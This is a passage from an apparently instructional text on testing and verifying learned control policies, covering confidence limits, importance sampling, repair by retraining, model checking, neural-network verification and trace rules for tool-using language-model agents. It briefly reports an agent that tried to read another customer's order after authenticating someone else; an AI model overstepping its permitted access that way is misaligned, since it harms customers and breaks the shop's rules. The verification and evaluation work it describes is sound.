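A tester who wants to allow some failures can use the Clopper–Pearson interval. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, use it to decide whether to accept a policy from an outside supplier who does not reveal how it works. After k failures in n runs, the upper limit is the rate p at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ:

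Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j) = δ, summed over j from 0 to k.

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j runs fail, and δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. With k = 0, the equation becomes (1 − p)^n = δ, as before. To claim a rate below 1%, the tester needs 473 runs if one of them fails and 628 if two do.

The tester has to choose the number of runs in advance. Suppose a tester plans 299 runs, sees one failure, and then continues to 473, hoping to see no more. A policy with a failure rate of exactly 1% would pass this two-stage test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

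The tester calculates a lower limit the same way, but uses the probability of k or more failures. If the edge policy falls in 10 of 500 deliveries, the lower limit is 1.1% and the upper limit is 3.4%, each at 95% confidence. The lower limit is above 1%, so the tester can reject the policy.

Many textbooks give a simpler interval, the observed rate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. If a test has no failures, the observed rate and the standard error are both zero, so this interval contains only zero. The edge policy would produce this interval in 36% of 50-delivery tests. The Clopper–Pearson limits keep their stated confidence for any number of runs and any true rate.

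Another option is Hoeffding's inequality, which *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Roohi and colleagues, 2020) uses to check PCTL formulas by sampling. The inequality applies to any score with known limits, including a total reward, but it needs many more runs when failures are rare. Claiming a failure rate below 1% would take 14,979 clean runs instead of 299.

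Wang and colleagues also have to assume that the true probability differs from the threshold in the formula. If the two are equal, no number of runs can settle which side of the threshold the policy is on, and if they are close, settling it takes a great many runs. A tester needs about 16,000 deliveries to have a 90% chance of showing that the hall policy's rate of 0.78% is below 1%.

All these calculations count failures, so the definition of a failure has to cover the whole requirement. GS and colleagues count an episode as failed if the policy either misses its goal or exceeds its safety limit. If only safety violations counted, a policy could have a perfect record by ending every episode immediately.

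### Independent runs and repeated use

The formulas also assume that the runs are independent. In a simulator, the tester can draw a new starting situation and new random disturbances for each run, but this is harder in a building. Suppose the floor stays wet or dry all day, and is wet on 4% of days. A tester who runs 299 deliveries of the edge policy in one day has a 96% chance of seeing no failures, because that is the chance that the day is dry. Adding deliveries on the same day would not lower that chance, so the tester would need to test on more days.

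A low failure rate per delivery can still make a failure likely over a long period of use. At a failure rate of 1%, a robot has a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 deliveries. To claim that the chance of any failure in 100 deliveries is at most 1%, the tester would need about 29,800 runs without a failure.

For tasks with several stages, the conclusion that test results support depends on whether a failed attempt sends the agent back to the start. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that might complete a dangerous task. In its example, an agent tries each of four stages ten times and fails every time. If each failure sends the agent back to the first stage, evaluators can claim with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps the stages it has passed, they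 can make the same claim for only 10 attempts.

### Importance sampling

Ordinary deliveries are an inefficient way to study falls on wet floors, since 96% of them take place on dry ones. Importance sampling tests dangerous situations more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards. Let P(x) be the probability of situation x in operation, Q(x) its probability in the tests, and f(x) the probability that the policy fails there. The failure rate is

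Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x).

The right-hand side is an average over the test situations, with each failure weighted by P(x)/Q(x). The tester therefore records this weight for each failure and 0 for each pass, then averages over all runs.

Suppose the tester runs the edge policy only on wet floors. Wet floors have probability 0.04 in operation and 1 in the tests, so each fall has a weight of 0.04. Half of the runs end in a fall, so the weighted average is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, the correct failure rate. The variance of a single result is 0.04² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0004, which is one forty-ninth of the variance for an ordinary delivery, 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. Therefore, 100 wet-floor deliveries give as precise an estimate as 4,900 ordinary ones.

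If the robot also falls on 1% of dry crossings, the true failure rate is 0.02 + 0.96 × 0.01 = 2.96%. The wet-floor tests still give 2%, however many the tester runs, and the tester can't detect the error from the results. The estimate is correct on average only if every situation in which the policy can fail has a nonzero probability of appearing in the tests.

Adding a few dry tests removes the bias, but most estimates are too low. If 10% of the tests use dry floors, a dry fall has a weight of 0.96/0.1 = 9.6. A set of 100 tests has a 90% chance of including no dry fall, and the estimate is then still about 2%. In the remaining cases, a single dry fall adds 9.6 percentage points. The estimates are right on average over many such sets, but their variance is about three times that of ordinary testing.

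Splitting the tests evenly between wet and dry floors reduces the variance of the estimate to about two-thirds of what ordinary sampling gives. The best split, with 23% of the tests on wet floors, reduces it to about half. Importance sampling reduces the variance a great deal when the tester knows where the failures are, but much less when they are spread widely.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

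The 23% comes from a formula in Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, which sets Q(x) in proportion to P(x)√f(x). A tester does not know f, the probability of failure, and cannot easily learn it from a policy that almost never fails. Uesato and colleagues solved this for learned agents by training a neural network on the agent's training log, which contains many failures because earlier versions of the agent fail more often. The network predicts the probability of failure from the starting situation, the stage of training and the amount of random exploration.

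They tested the idea on a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell. To find a failure, their method draws random starting situations (1,000 for the car and 10,000 for the humanoid) and runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure. It repeats this until the agent fails. The table gives median results over five agents.

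| Task | Episodes to find a failure at random | With the predictor | Typical saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

The humanoid's training took fewer than 300,000 episodes. A random tester would need more than that for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, so a test as long as the training could easily suggest that the agent never falls. Random testing took an average of 77 hours to find a failure, while the predictor needed 70 minutes of training and then about 6 minutes of search.

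The method reduced the number of test episodes by much less for estimating the failure rate than for finding a failure. To come within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, it needed 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000 (about 14 times fewer) and 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000 (about 34 times fewer). The reduction was smaller because an accurate estimate requires tests that cover every common kind of failure, while finding a failure takes only one dangerous situation.

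The approach assumes that weaker versions of the agent fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. The predicted probabilities need not be accurate, because only their relative sizes affect Q. If an early agent fails ten times as often as the final one in every situation, Q stays the same. But if the final agent has a new weakness, the predictor may assign a low failure probability to the situations that expose it. The tests will then rarely include those situations, and the estimate will usually be too low.

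Uesato and colleagues checked their estimates against millions of ordinary episodes, which suggests their predictors covered the main failures. A tester who could run that many episodes would not need importance sampling. The researchers suggest running ordinary tests alongside the weighted ones and using the ordinary estimate if the ordinary tests produce several failures. This at most doubles the number of runs.

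Later tools, including Indago, use training logs mainly to search for failures. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, found that the logs can be out of date. When they reran 4,547 logged parking situations with the finished agent, it passed more than half of those logged as failures (71) and failed 20 of those logged as passes. Their tool learns from the log to simulate whole episodes, and they count a failure only after confirming it with the finished agent.

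### Failures in long runs

The weights above depend only on the starting situation. If the tester also changes disturbances during the run, the weight is the product of one ratio per step. For example, if the tests double the probability of a gust at each of 20 steps, a run with all 20 gusts has a weight of about one millionth. Small errors in choosing Q therefore multiply, and a few runs can dominate the estimate.

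Delecki and colleagues reduce this problem with a neural network that chooses the distribution of disturbances from the current state. They train it to produce runs that resemble failures, starting from near misses so that it has something to learn from. In one test, a controller balanced a pendulum that could fall to either side. Two hundred ordinary samples contained no falls, while the trained network produced falls in both directions. The method estimated failure rates more accurately than ordinary sampling and earlier forms of importance sampling on all four systems they tried.

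Several papers from 2026 address the remaining difficulties. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* describes a policy for the four-legged Go2 robot that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 simulated runs. Ordinary testing would take about 280,000 runs to collect 100 failures, so its tests concentrate on risky situations but include enough others that every situation can still occur. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* adds a guarantee for a limited number of weighted runs, a case the Clopper–Pearson interval does not cover. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* applies importance sampling to the outputs of language models. It warns that even when the tests produce more failures, the estimate can be far too low if they miss the failures that matter most in ordinary use.

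### The distribution and the simulator

Every estimate so far is based on the assumption that floors are wet in 4% of deliveries. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) calls such an assumption the operational likelihood model. If the true figure is below 2%, the edge policy meets the 99% requirement. A tester who records results separately for wet and dry floors can recalculate the failure rate for a new building without new tests, provided the robot behaves the same way there.

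More simulated runs cannot make up for uncertainty about how often the floor is wet. Suppose the 4% comes from a log of 300 deliveries, 12 of them on wet floors. The 95% interval for the share of wet-floor deliveries runs from about 2% to 7%, so the edge policy's failure rate could be between about 1% and 3.5%, even if the tester knows exactly how often it falls on a wet ledge.

The simulator adds a separate error. If the simulated floor has too much grip, the robot might fall in 20% of simulated wet crossings but 50% of real ones. The simulated failure rate would then be 0.8%, so the edge policy would appear to meet the requirement. A few dozen real crossings on a wet ledge, with a safety line to catch the robot, would probably reveal the difference.

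GS and colleagues measure part of this risk by adding noise to the policy's observations and actions. They calculate a failure limit for each combination of noise levels, then list the conditions under which the policy is acceptable. These limits apply only to the kinds of noise they add. Similarly, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues have to assume that an agent is no more likely to succeed in deployment than in the prepared test situations, an assumption they cannot check with those tests.

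### Retraining on the crashes

Once testing has found failures, developers often add them to the training data. Kang and colleagues repaired the BipedalWalker policy this way with each of the six test generators. For each repair, they trained on 10,000 recorded steps from crashing runs and 90,000 from normal ones, drawing each crash step ten times as often as each normal step. They then ran the same test generator on the repaired policy for another 12 hours, with the same initial seeds. They also ran the repaired policy on the 1,000 fixed cases, 16 of which the original policy had failed.

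| Source of the crashes used for repair | Change in crashes found by the same tool | Failures in the 1,000 fixed cases | New failures among them | Change in crashes found by random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8% | 26 | 20 | −8% |
| MDPFuzz | −20% | 13 | 9 | −11% |
| CureFuzz | 0% | 17 | 13 | +48% |
| G-Model | −14% | 13 | 11 | +28% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −12% | 16 | 14 | −18% |
| QDFuzz | −42% | 19 | 15 | +15% |

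The QDFuzz repair looks best when retested with QDFuzz, which found 42% fewer crashes than before. But random testing found 15% more crashes, and MDPFuzz found 31% more. The repair apparently helped mostly in the situations that QDFuzz tends to generate. The SeqDivFuzz repair was the only one after which all six tools found fewer crashes, with reductions from 2% to 80%.

Each repair fixed between 10 and 14 of the original 16 failures and introduced between 9 and 20 regressions, which are cases that the policy passed before the repair and failed afterwards. Some of these changes may come from retraining itself, whatever the data. A repair that used only normal steps would help to separate the effect of retraining from the effect of the data, but the comparison does not include one.

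A sample of 1,000 cases is also too small to rank the repairs. The MDPFuzz repair fixed 12 cases and broke 9. If it had no overall effect, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about two-thirds of the time. The G-Model repair seems to lower the failure rate from 1.6% to 1.3%, but 12 hours of random testing found 28% more crashes after the repair. Unless the number of tests changed a great deal, the random testing is better evidence because it covers hundreds of thousands of cases. A tester would need roughly 20,000 runs with each policy for an 80% chance of confirming a drop of that size, or a little over half an hour per policy at a tenth of a second per run.

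### Failure monitors

Developers can also use the crashes to train a monitor, a program that watches the policy and warns of a coming failure. Kang and colleagues trained a classifier on 25-step recordings of the robot's observations and actions. Its accuracy ranged from 93% to 100%, even on crashes from a different tool, and it raised false alarms on at most 5.2% of normal recordings.

A monitor can miss many crashes and still have high accuracy, because only 30% of the recordings contained a crash. The monitor trained on crashes from random testing was 93.2% accurate when tested on those from CureFuzz, with a false-alarm rate of 0.24%. Nearly all its errors were therefore missed crashes, and it missed about 22% of the crashes in that test.

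The task was also easier than real monitoring. Each crash recording covered the last 25 steps before the crash, when the robot may already have been losing its balance. A monitor in use has to check the robot continuously, with many more chances for a false alarm, and it has to warn early enough for someone to act.

### Retesting a repaired policy

Repairing a policy by retraining it can change its behaviour anywhere, so a tester cannot count the 299 deliveries it passed before the repair towards the new policy's total. More training does not guarantee a safer policy. Uesato and colleagues evaluated 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training and found that later versions were sometimes less reliable than earlier ones.

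The new estimate needs cases that the developers did not use for the repair. Suppose they retrain the edge policy on 20 falls, and it learns to take the hall from those exact starting positions but still takes the ledge from everywhere else. It would pass all 20 old cases and still fall in nearly 2% of new deliveries. Uesato and colleagues saw a similar effect when they reran the situations in which agents had failed during training. One humanoid agent passed all of them but still failed elsewhere. Old failures are worth keeping as regression tests, but their results should not count toward the estimate.

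Repeated retesting also makes it more likely that some policy will pass by chance, even with new cases each time. Suppose developers produce ten repaired policies in turn, each with a failure rate of exactly 1%, and release the first to complete 299 clean runs. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so there is a 40% chance that at least one does. Raising the requirement to 528 clean runs lowers this chance to about 5%.

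### What a test report must state

A reader needs to know which policy the result applies to, under what conditions, and how the tester obtained the result. The test report entries below are for an invented test of the hall policy, after the developers had rejected the edge policy.

| Item | Entry for the hall policy |
|---|---|
| Policy | Exact version of the weights, and whether it chooses actions at random |
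| Requirement | Dock within eight steps without falling, in at least 99% of deliveries |
| Oracle | How the simulator detects a fall and a docking |
| Situations | Floor wet in 4% of deliveries, from a log of 300 |
| Simulator | Version, and the results of any comparison with the real building |
| Runs | 16,000 independent deliveries, a number fixed in advance |
| Undecided runs | None (any simulator crashes would appear here) |
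| Result | 125 late deliveries and no falls, a failure rate of 0.78% |
| Upper limit | 0.93%, at 97.5% confidence |
| Earlier tests | Second of at most two policies, with no cases reused from training |

The confidence is 97.5% instead of 95% because the developers planned to test up to two policies. If the tester used importance sampling, the report should also give the test distribution and the largest weight, since one failure with a large weight can change the estimate considerably. The report should list failures found by a search separately, with the search method and the number of runs, so that readers don't mistake failures divided by runs for a failure rate.

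## Proving a requirement instead of sampling runs

The tests of the hall policy used 16,000 deliveries to put an upper limit of 0.93% on the failure rate. If the robot's transition table is correct, a short calculation gives a failure rate of exactly 1 in 128 without running any deliveries. In this method, called probabilistic model checking, a program takes the Markov chain that results from fixing the policy and computes the probability that a run satisfies the formula.

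### The robot's exact probabilities

The edge policy docks in two steps or not at all, so the deadline doesn't affect its success probability. That probability is 0.98, as listed in the table of transitions, and the policy fails the requirement.

The hall policy takes slightly more work because the robot can stay in the hall. Let p(k) be the probability that a robot in the hall docks within k more steps. With no steps left, p(0) = 0. Otherwise,

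p(k) = 0.5 + 0.5 × p(k − 1),

because the next attempt either succeeds or leaves the robot in the hall with one step fewer. This gives 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, or 1 − 0.5^k in general. Reaching the hall uses one of the eight steps, so the success probability is 1 − 0.5^7, about 0.992, and the policy passes. A seven-step deadline gives 1 − 0.5^6, the 98.4% that fell short earlier.

Without a deadline, the probability of docking no longer depends on the number of steps left, and the equation becomes p = 0.5 + 0.5p. Its solution is p = 1, so the robot is certain to dock eventually, which no test could establish. A larger chain has one such equation for each state, and the model checker solves them together.

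The program can also run without a fixed policy and use the best action in every state. In the robot's start state, it compares 0.98 with 0.992 and keeps the larger. The result is an upper limit for every possible policy, including those nobody has trained.

### Building only the states a policy reaches

Real models have far more than five states, and listing them all may use up the computer's memory. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that lists only the states a trained policy can reach. It begins at the starting state, looks up the policy's action there, and adds the states to which that action can lead. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear, then passes the resulting chain to a model checker called Storm. For the hall policy, the tool would leave out the ledge and the fall because that policy never reaches them.

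The tool only needs the policy's chosen actions, so it is limited by the number of states rather than the number of layers in the neural network. In the largest example, an agent has to avoid two moving obstacles on a grid. Gross and colleagues used a laptop with 8 GB of memory.

| Grid | Transitions in the full model | States in the policy's chain | Transitions in the chain | Time to build the chain | Time to check it |
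|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 118.6 million | 1,000,000 | 29.3 million | 52 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 11 × 11 | 212.0 million | 1,771,561 | 52.4 million | 65 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 12 × 12 | 359.8 million | 2,985,984 | 89.2 million | 110 minutes | failed |

On the 10 × 10 grid, Storm ran out of memory on the full model but could check the chain. Fixing the policy removed three-quarters of the transitions but only 7% of the states. The chain has exactly 100 × 100 × 100 states, one for each combination of positions of the agent and the two obstacles, so the policy can reach every combination. A bigger computer would help with a third obstacle, which would raise the number of states to 100 million, but each further obstacle would multiply that number by 100 again.

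The savings are larger when a policy visits only a small part of its environment. In the same study, a taxi policy reached 252 of 8,576 states, and the tool built the policy's chain in about five seconds.

### Policies that choose at random

If a policy picks its actions at random, the chain has to combine them. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is

Σ π(a | s) × P(s, a, s′), summed over all actions a,

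where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses a. For example, a robot that takes the edge route in 40% of deliveries succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.992 = 0.987, which fails the requirement.

COOL-MC originally used a shortcut, which was to assume that the agent always takes its most probable action. That shortcut would pass this robot with a result of 0.992. Gross and Spieker compared the shortcut with the full calculation on a game in which a climber has to dodge falling objects. The shortcut gave a collision probability of 0, and the full calculation gave 1.

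The difference can be this large because the formula set no time limit. A policy that looks perfectly safe when it always takes its most probable action can still be certain to fail eventually if its random choices carry a small risk at every step. The full calculation took 22 minutes instead of 2.5 because the random policy reached five times as many states.

Both calculations require a memoryless policy, one whose action depends only on the current state. A language model can be the policy if it meets this restriction, as in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025).

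### Policies written by language models

A language model can also write a policy's neural network instead of acting as the policy. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) gave two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, a description of an environment and a PCTL formula, and asked them to write all the network's weights as numbers, without training the network. Storm then checked each network against the formula. If the network violated it, the language model received the computed probability and some of the network's decisions, and tried again.

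Writing weights by hand is possible because small networks can express exact rules. Most of their neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output a weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For whole numbers f and c, the difference

relu(f − c + 1) − relu(f − c)

is 1 if f is at least c, and 0 otherwise. With c = 4, two neurons can therefore tell a taxi whether it has at least four units of fuel.

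In all 18 runs on three small environments, the first network already reached the best possible probability. A harder requirement was that a taxi must complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger while it had less than four units of fuel. All six runs eventually met this requirement. In one of them, the first network met it with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states. The language model then corrected the network using a list of optimal actions, which raised the share of states where it chose optimally to 98.4% but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. One round of feedback from Storm restored that probability to 1.

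A tester who judged these networks by their percentage of correct actions would have chosen the wrong one, because that percentage gives equal weight to every state, including those the taxi never visits. A network can be wrong in most of those states without harm, but one wrong action on the taxi's usual route can make every run fail.

Gross also ran six taxi networks, written for two jobs, on a version of the task with three jobs. Four completed the third job with probability 1, and two with probability 0. The check for two jobs could not have revealed this difference because it stopped when the second job was done. These results come from networks with at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The public environments may also have been in the language models' training data.

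### Proving a property of the network

COOL-MC queries a network for one action at a time, so it can't cover continuous inputs. A sensor reading between 0 and 1, for example, has too many possible values to try. Neural-network verification instead proves a relation between inputs and outputs for a whole region of inputs.

Suppose a new version of the delivery robot measures how wet the floor is before it chooses a route, with readings x from 0 (dry) to 1 (soaked). Its network has two neurons,

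h₁ = relu(4x − 1) and h₂ = relu(4x − 3),

and it takes the hall if h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 is positive. The property to prove is that the robot takes the hall for every reading from 0.5 to 1.

The simplest method calculates a range for each neuron. Over these readings, h₁ lies between 1 and 3, and h₂ between 0 and 1. Combining the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂ gives 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the method can't prove the property. But the two values never occur together, since h₁ is smallest at x = 0.5 and h₂ is largest at x = 1.

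Splitting the problem into cases solves this. For readings up to 0.75, h₂ is 0 and the result is 4x − 1.5, which is at least 0.5. Above 0.75, both neurons are on and the result is always 1.5. The result is positive in both cases, so the property holds for every reading in the region.

Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 100 ReLUs has up to 2^100 cases, about 10^30. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main obstacle for solvers that work through the cases.

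Another method keeps track of how the neurons depend on the input. Between 0.5 and 1, h₂ never rises above the straight line 2x − 1. Replacing h₂ with this line gives

(4x − 1) − (2x − 1) − 0.5 = 2x − 0.5,

which is at least 0.5 throughout the region. This proves the property without any splitting. In larger networks the straight lines are often too loose, so the best tools combine them with splitting.

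### The ACAS Xu networks

*Reluplex* (2017) made neural-network verification practical for a real control problem. Its test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X system used in the stress tests described earlier. The prototype uses neural networks to choose collision-avoidance advice.

Reluplex is a solver, a program that determines whether a set of constraints has a solution. The constraints describe the network, the region of inputs, and a violation of the property. A solution is an input for which the network violates the property, and if none exists, the property is proved. Reluplex is complete, meaning that, given enough time, it always reaches one of these two answers.

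Reluplex's main improvement was to put off the splitting. According to *DeepSafe* (2017), it solves the linear constraints from the weighted sums first and deals with the ReLU constraints only as they become necessary. Many never do. In the robot's network, h₁ is on for every reading from 0.5 to 1, so only h₂ needs splitting and there are two cases instead of four. With this approach, Reluplex proved safety properties of ACAS Xu networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle.

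### Current network verifiers

Networks have grown a great deal since 2017, and an annual competition now compares the tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, ranked 13 of them on the same tasks, using hardware of equal cost. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer, which discourages guessing.

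α,β-CROWN won the competition, ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT. It propagates straight-line bounds through the network, adjusts the lines to tighten the bounds, and splits the problem where the bounds are still too loose. It handles many cases in parallel on graphics processors. The competition's benchmarks still include the ACAS Xu networks, along with much larger image classifiers. However, a typical property of an image classifier concerns small changes to one image, so each new image needs its own proof.

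A correct proof may not apply exactly to the program that runs, because many verifiers treat the weights and inputs as exact real numbers, while computers round them. The margin in the robot's network is at least 0.5, so rounding makes no difference, but with a margin of 0.00001 it might change the robot's choice. In earlier competitions, one tool could prove a property while another gave a counterexample that violated it only within the permitted rounding error, and both results could count as correct.

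The 2026 rules require the counterexample's input to lie exactly in the specified region. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets points, but the organisers don't count the result against tools that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues admit that this is a compromise and that verdicts very close to the boundary can still depend on how a particular computer runs the network.

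### Networks in a control loop

A proof about a network covers one decision, but a collision usually results from a series of them. The robot's network provably chooses the hall when the floor is wet, but this doesn't prove that the robot docks on time. To prove that, an engineer has to combine the network with a model of how the environment changes after each decision.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for such combined systems, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. In one benchmark, a neural network controls a car that follows another. Both drive at about 30 m/s, roughly 80 to 100 m apart, when the car in front suddenly slows down. The task is to prove that the gap stays above a safe distance for the next five seconds.

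The tools calculate with sets of states instead of single runs:

1. Begin with the set of all permitted starting positions and speeds.
2. Compute a set that contains every command the network could give in those states.
3. Use the equations of motion to compute a set that contains every state the cars could reach in the next 0.1 seconds.
4. Repeat the last two steps until five seconds have passed.

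If none of the 50 resulting sets touches the unsafe region, every run is safe. Each set must contain every reachable state, but it usually contains some unreachable ones too, and the excess carries over to the next step. If each step widened the set by an extra 10%, the last set would be about 117 times as wide as it should be. It might then overlap the unsafe region even if no real run entered it, and the result would be inconclusive.

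Small starting regions reduce this problem, but each proof then covers less. In one benchmark with a simple car model, the starting position varies by only 0.05 in each direction, and the speed and heading by 0.01. An engineer might need 10,000 such proofs to cover a range ten times wider in all four quantities. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) found that some tools had become up to ten times faster in a year. For this car, a tenfold speed-up would make the range that can be covered in the same computing time only about 1.8 times wider in each quantity.

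Another benchmark, VerticalCAS, puts a variant of ACAS X in a loop. Its nine networks, each with 100 ReLUs, advise a pilot to climb, descend or do nothing. The previous advice determines which network advises next, and the pilot's response changes that network's input. Separate proofs about each network could therefore miss a collision caused by several instructions in a row that each look reasonable. Sasaki and colleagues note that most verification research still deals with networks in isolation.

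### What a proof depends on

A proof shows only that the policy satisfies the formula, so it can't catch a mistake in the formula itself. A model checker given the flawed formula from earlier, F≤8 (¬fallen → dock), would pass the edge policy without warning about the falls.

The property also depends on how accurate the sensors are. The network that measures wetness takes the hall for any reading above 0.375, so the property still holds if the wetness is 0.5 and the sensor reads less than 0.125 too low. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (Gross, Simão and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to calculate the effect of larger errors. For every state, the method collects all the actions the policy might take if its observation were wrong by up to a chosen amount. The model checker then computes the highest and lowest probability of success over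 these possibilities.

Suppose dry floors give readings up to 0.1 and wet ones at least 0.5, and the sensor can be wrong by 0.2. The robot still takes the ledge on every dry floor, but it may now take it on wet ones too. Its success probability is 0.9997 at best and 0.98 at worst. In the worst case, the sensor makes every wet floor look dry. If this happened on only one wet floor in ten, the probability would be about 0.998, so an engineer who knows how often the sensor fails should use that rate instead of the worst case.

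The probabilities in the model need the same scrutiny. The hall policy meets the requirement only if each attempt to leave the hall succeeds at least 48.2% of the time, and the model's figure of 50% is barely above this. If we know only that the true figure is between 45% and 55%, the policy's probability of success is between 0.985 and 0.996, and the proof can't settle whether it meets the requirement. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) explains that Storm can work with ranges like these directly. Storm can also handle models in which the agent sees only part of the state.

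### Whether a model can be good enough

Proof is most useful for questions that tests can't answer. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, studied policies for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nobody can try out an untested policy on patients, so researchers usually estimate its effect from records of patients whom doctors treated differently. Gross argues that these estimates vary and have no formal guarantee, whereas model checking gives exact probabilities.

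His model has 717 states and 25 combinations of drugs and fluids. Storm computed a survival probability of 0.8751 for the trained policy and showed that no policy could do better in the model. The worst possible policy would achieve 0.633. Further analysis found a weakness that the survival probability doesn't show. The policy relied mainly on the dose of fluids given in the previous four hours, which was the most influential input in 93.4% of states, rather than on the patient's condition.

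The same study's figure is accurate to four decimal places only within the model, and may be a poor estimate of patients' actual survival rate. Gross warns that the model's states are clusters of patients who differ in many ways, and that treatment may have changed since the records were collected between 2001 and 2012. The model also has about 17,900 combinations of state and treatment, with probabilities estimated from about 17,000 patients. Each patient contributes several decisions, but some combinations are probably still rare in the records.

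Dong, Zhao and Huang (2021) make a more general objection in *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*. They point out that there is usually no formal model for a learned robot policy in a real environment, and that a probabilistic model is unlikely to capture everything that can happen. To use model checking anyway, they record runs of the robot, sort the states into five levels of risk, such as 2 to 3 m from the nearest obstacle, and count how often the robot moves from one level to another. They then run the model checker on a chain with these measured frequencies.

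The method combines proof with sampling, so it has the weaknesses of sampling. If the recorded runs contain no collision, the simplest version of the method gives collisions a probability of 0. A record of fifty deliveries by the edge policy may well contain no fall, and the model checker would then wrongly report a proof that the robot always docks. Dong and colleagues mention estimates with confidence intervals, which would avoid this mistake. The five levels also discard information. The chain treats a robot 1.5 m from a wall the same whether it is driving towards the wall or away from it.

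The force of these objections depends on the environment. The rules of a board game or a piece of software are known exactly, so a proof about them can be worth more than any number of tests. In a building, someone has to measure the probabilities, but a model can still reduce the testing needed. Showing that each attempt to leave the hall succeeds more than 48.2% of the time takes about 6,600 attempts, or 3,300 deliveries, compared with the 16,000 needed to test the hall policy's failure rate directly.

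That saving relies on each attempt being independent of the last. Suppose the hall is quiet during half of the deliveries and crowded during the other half, and each attempt succeeds 75% of the time in a quiet hall but only 25% of the time in a crowded one. The first attempt still succeeds half the time, so an engineer who measured only first attempts would build the same model as before. But the robot would miss its deadline in 6.7% of deliveries, not the 0.8% that model predicts. The model needs separate states for a quiet and a crowded hall to give the right answer.

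An engineer can look for this kind of mistake by comparing the model's other predictions with real deliveries. In the original model, the first three attempts all fail in 12.5% of deliveries, while with the crowds this happens in about 22%. A hundred deliveries have roughly an 80% chance of revealing the difference, and measuring the failure rate itself would take far more.

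## Specifying and testing language-model agents

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models that act through tools, which are functions the model can call to search a database, send an email or edit a file. The language model is the policy. The state is the text so far, including the user's messages and the results of earlier calls, and the action is the model's next message or tool call.

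Model checking is rarely possible for such an agent. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are word fragments. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens, while the largest chain that COOL-MC built had about three million states. Nobody knows the probability that a customer will send a particular reply either. But traces are easy to collect, because the software that runs the agent can log every message, call and result. Most formal work on these agents therefore checks traces.

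### Rules about tool calls

An atomic proposition can be a fact about one tool call, such as "the agent reads an order". Suppose a shop requires its agent to authenticate the customer before reading any order. With an operator O ("once"), which is true if something holds now or held at an earlier step, the rule is

G (read → O authenticated).

The formula ¬read U authenticated would be too strict, because it is false for a conversation in which the customer only asks about opening hours and never authenticates.

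Both formulas let a customer log in as herself and then read somebody else's order. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe an agent that authenticated a customer and then tried to fetch an order belonging to another person. To forbid this, the formula has to connect the two calls through their data:

G ∀o (read(o) → O authenticated(owner(o))).

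Before the agent reads any order, it must have authenticated the order's owner. Ordinary LTL has no quantifier to express "for every order". Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds quantifiers, along with time limits such as "within the last 24 hours".

| Requirement | What the trace has to record |
|---|---|
| Authenticate the customer before reading an order | Calls, their results and the order's owner |
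| Refund only to the original payment method or an existing gift card | The order's payment method and the customer's gift cards |
| Operate a device at most twice in six hours | The time of each call |
| Get the customer's agreement before cancelling an order | Whether the customer agreed, and to what |
| Write a faithful summary | The document, the summary and somebody's judgement of whether they match |

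The requirement that a summary be faithful is hard to express as a formula because the tool calls record only that the agent opened a document and sent some text. A tester can ask a person or another language model to compare the text with the document, then add the verdict as a proposition, *faithful*. This makes the formula easy to write, but the result of checking it is only as reliable as that verdict.

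### Safety and completed tasks

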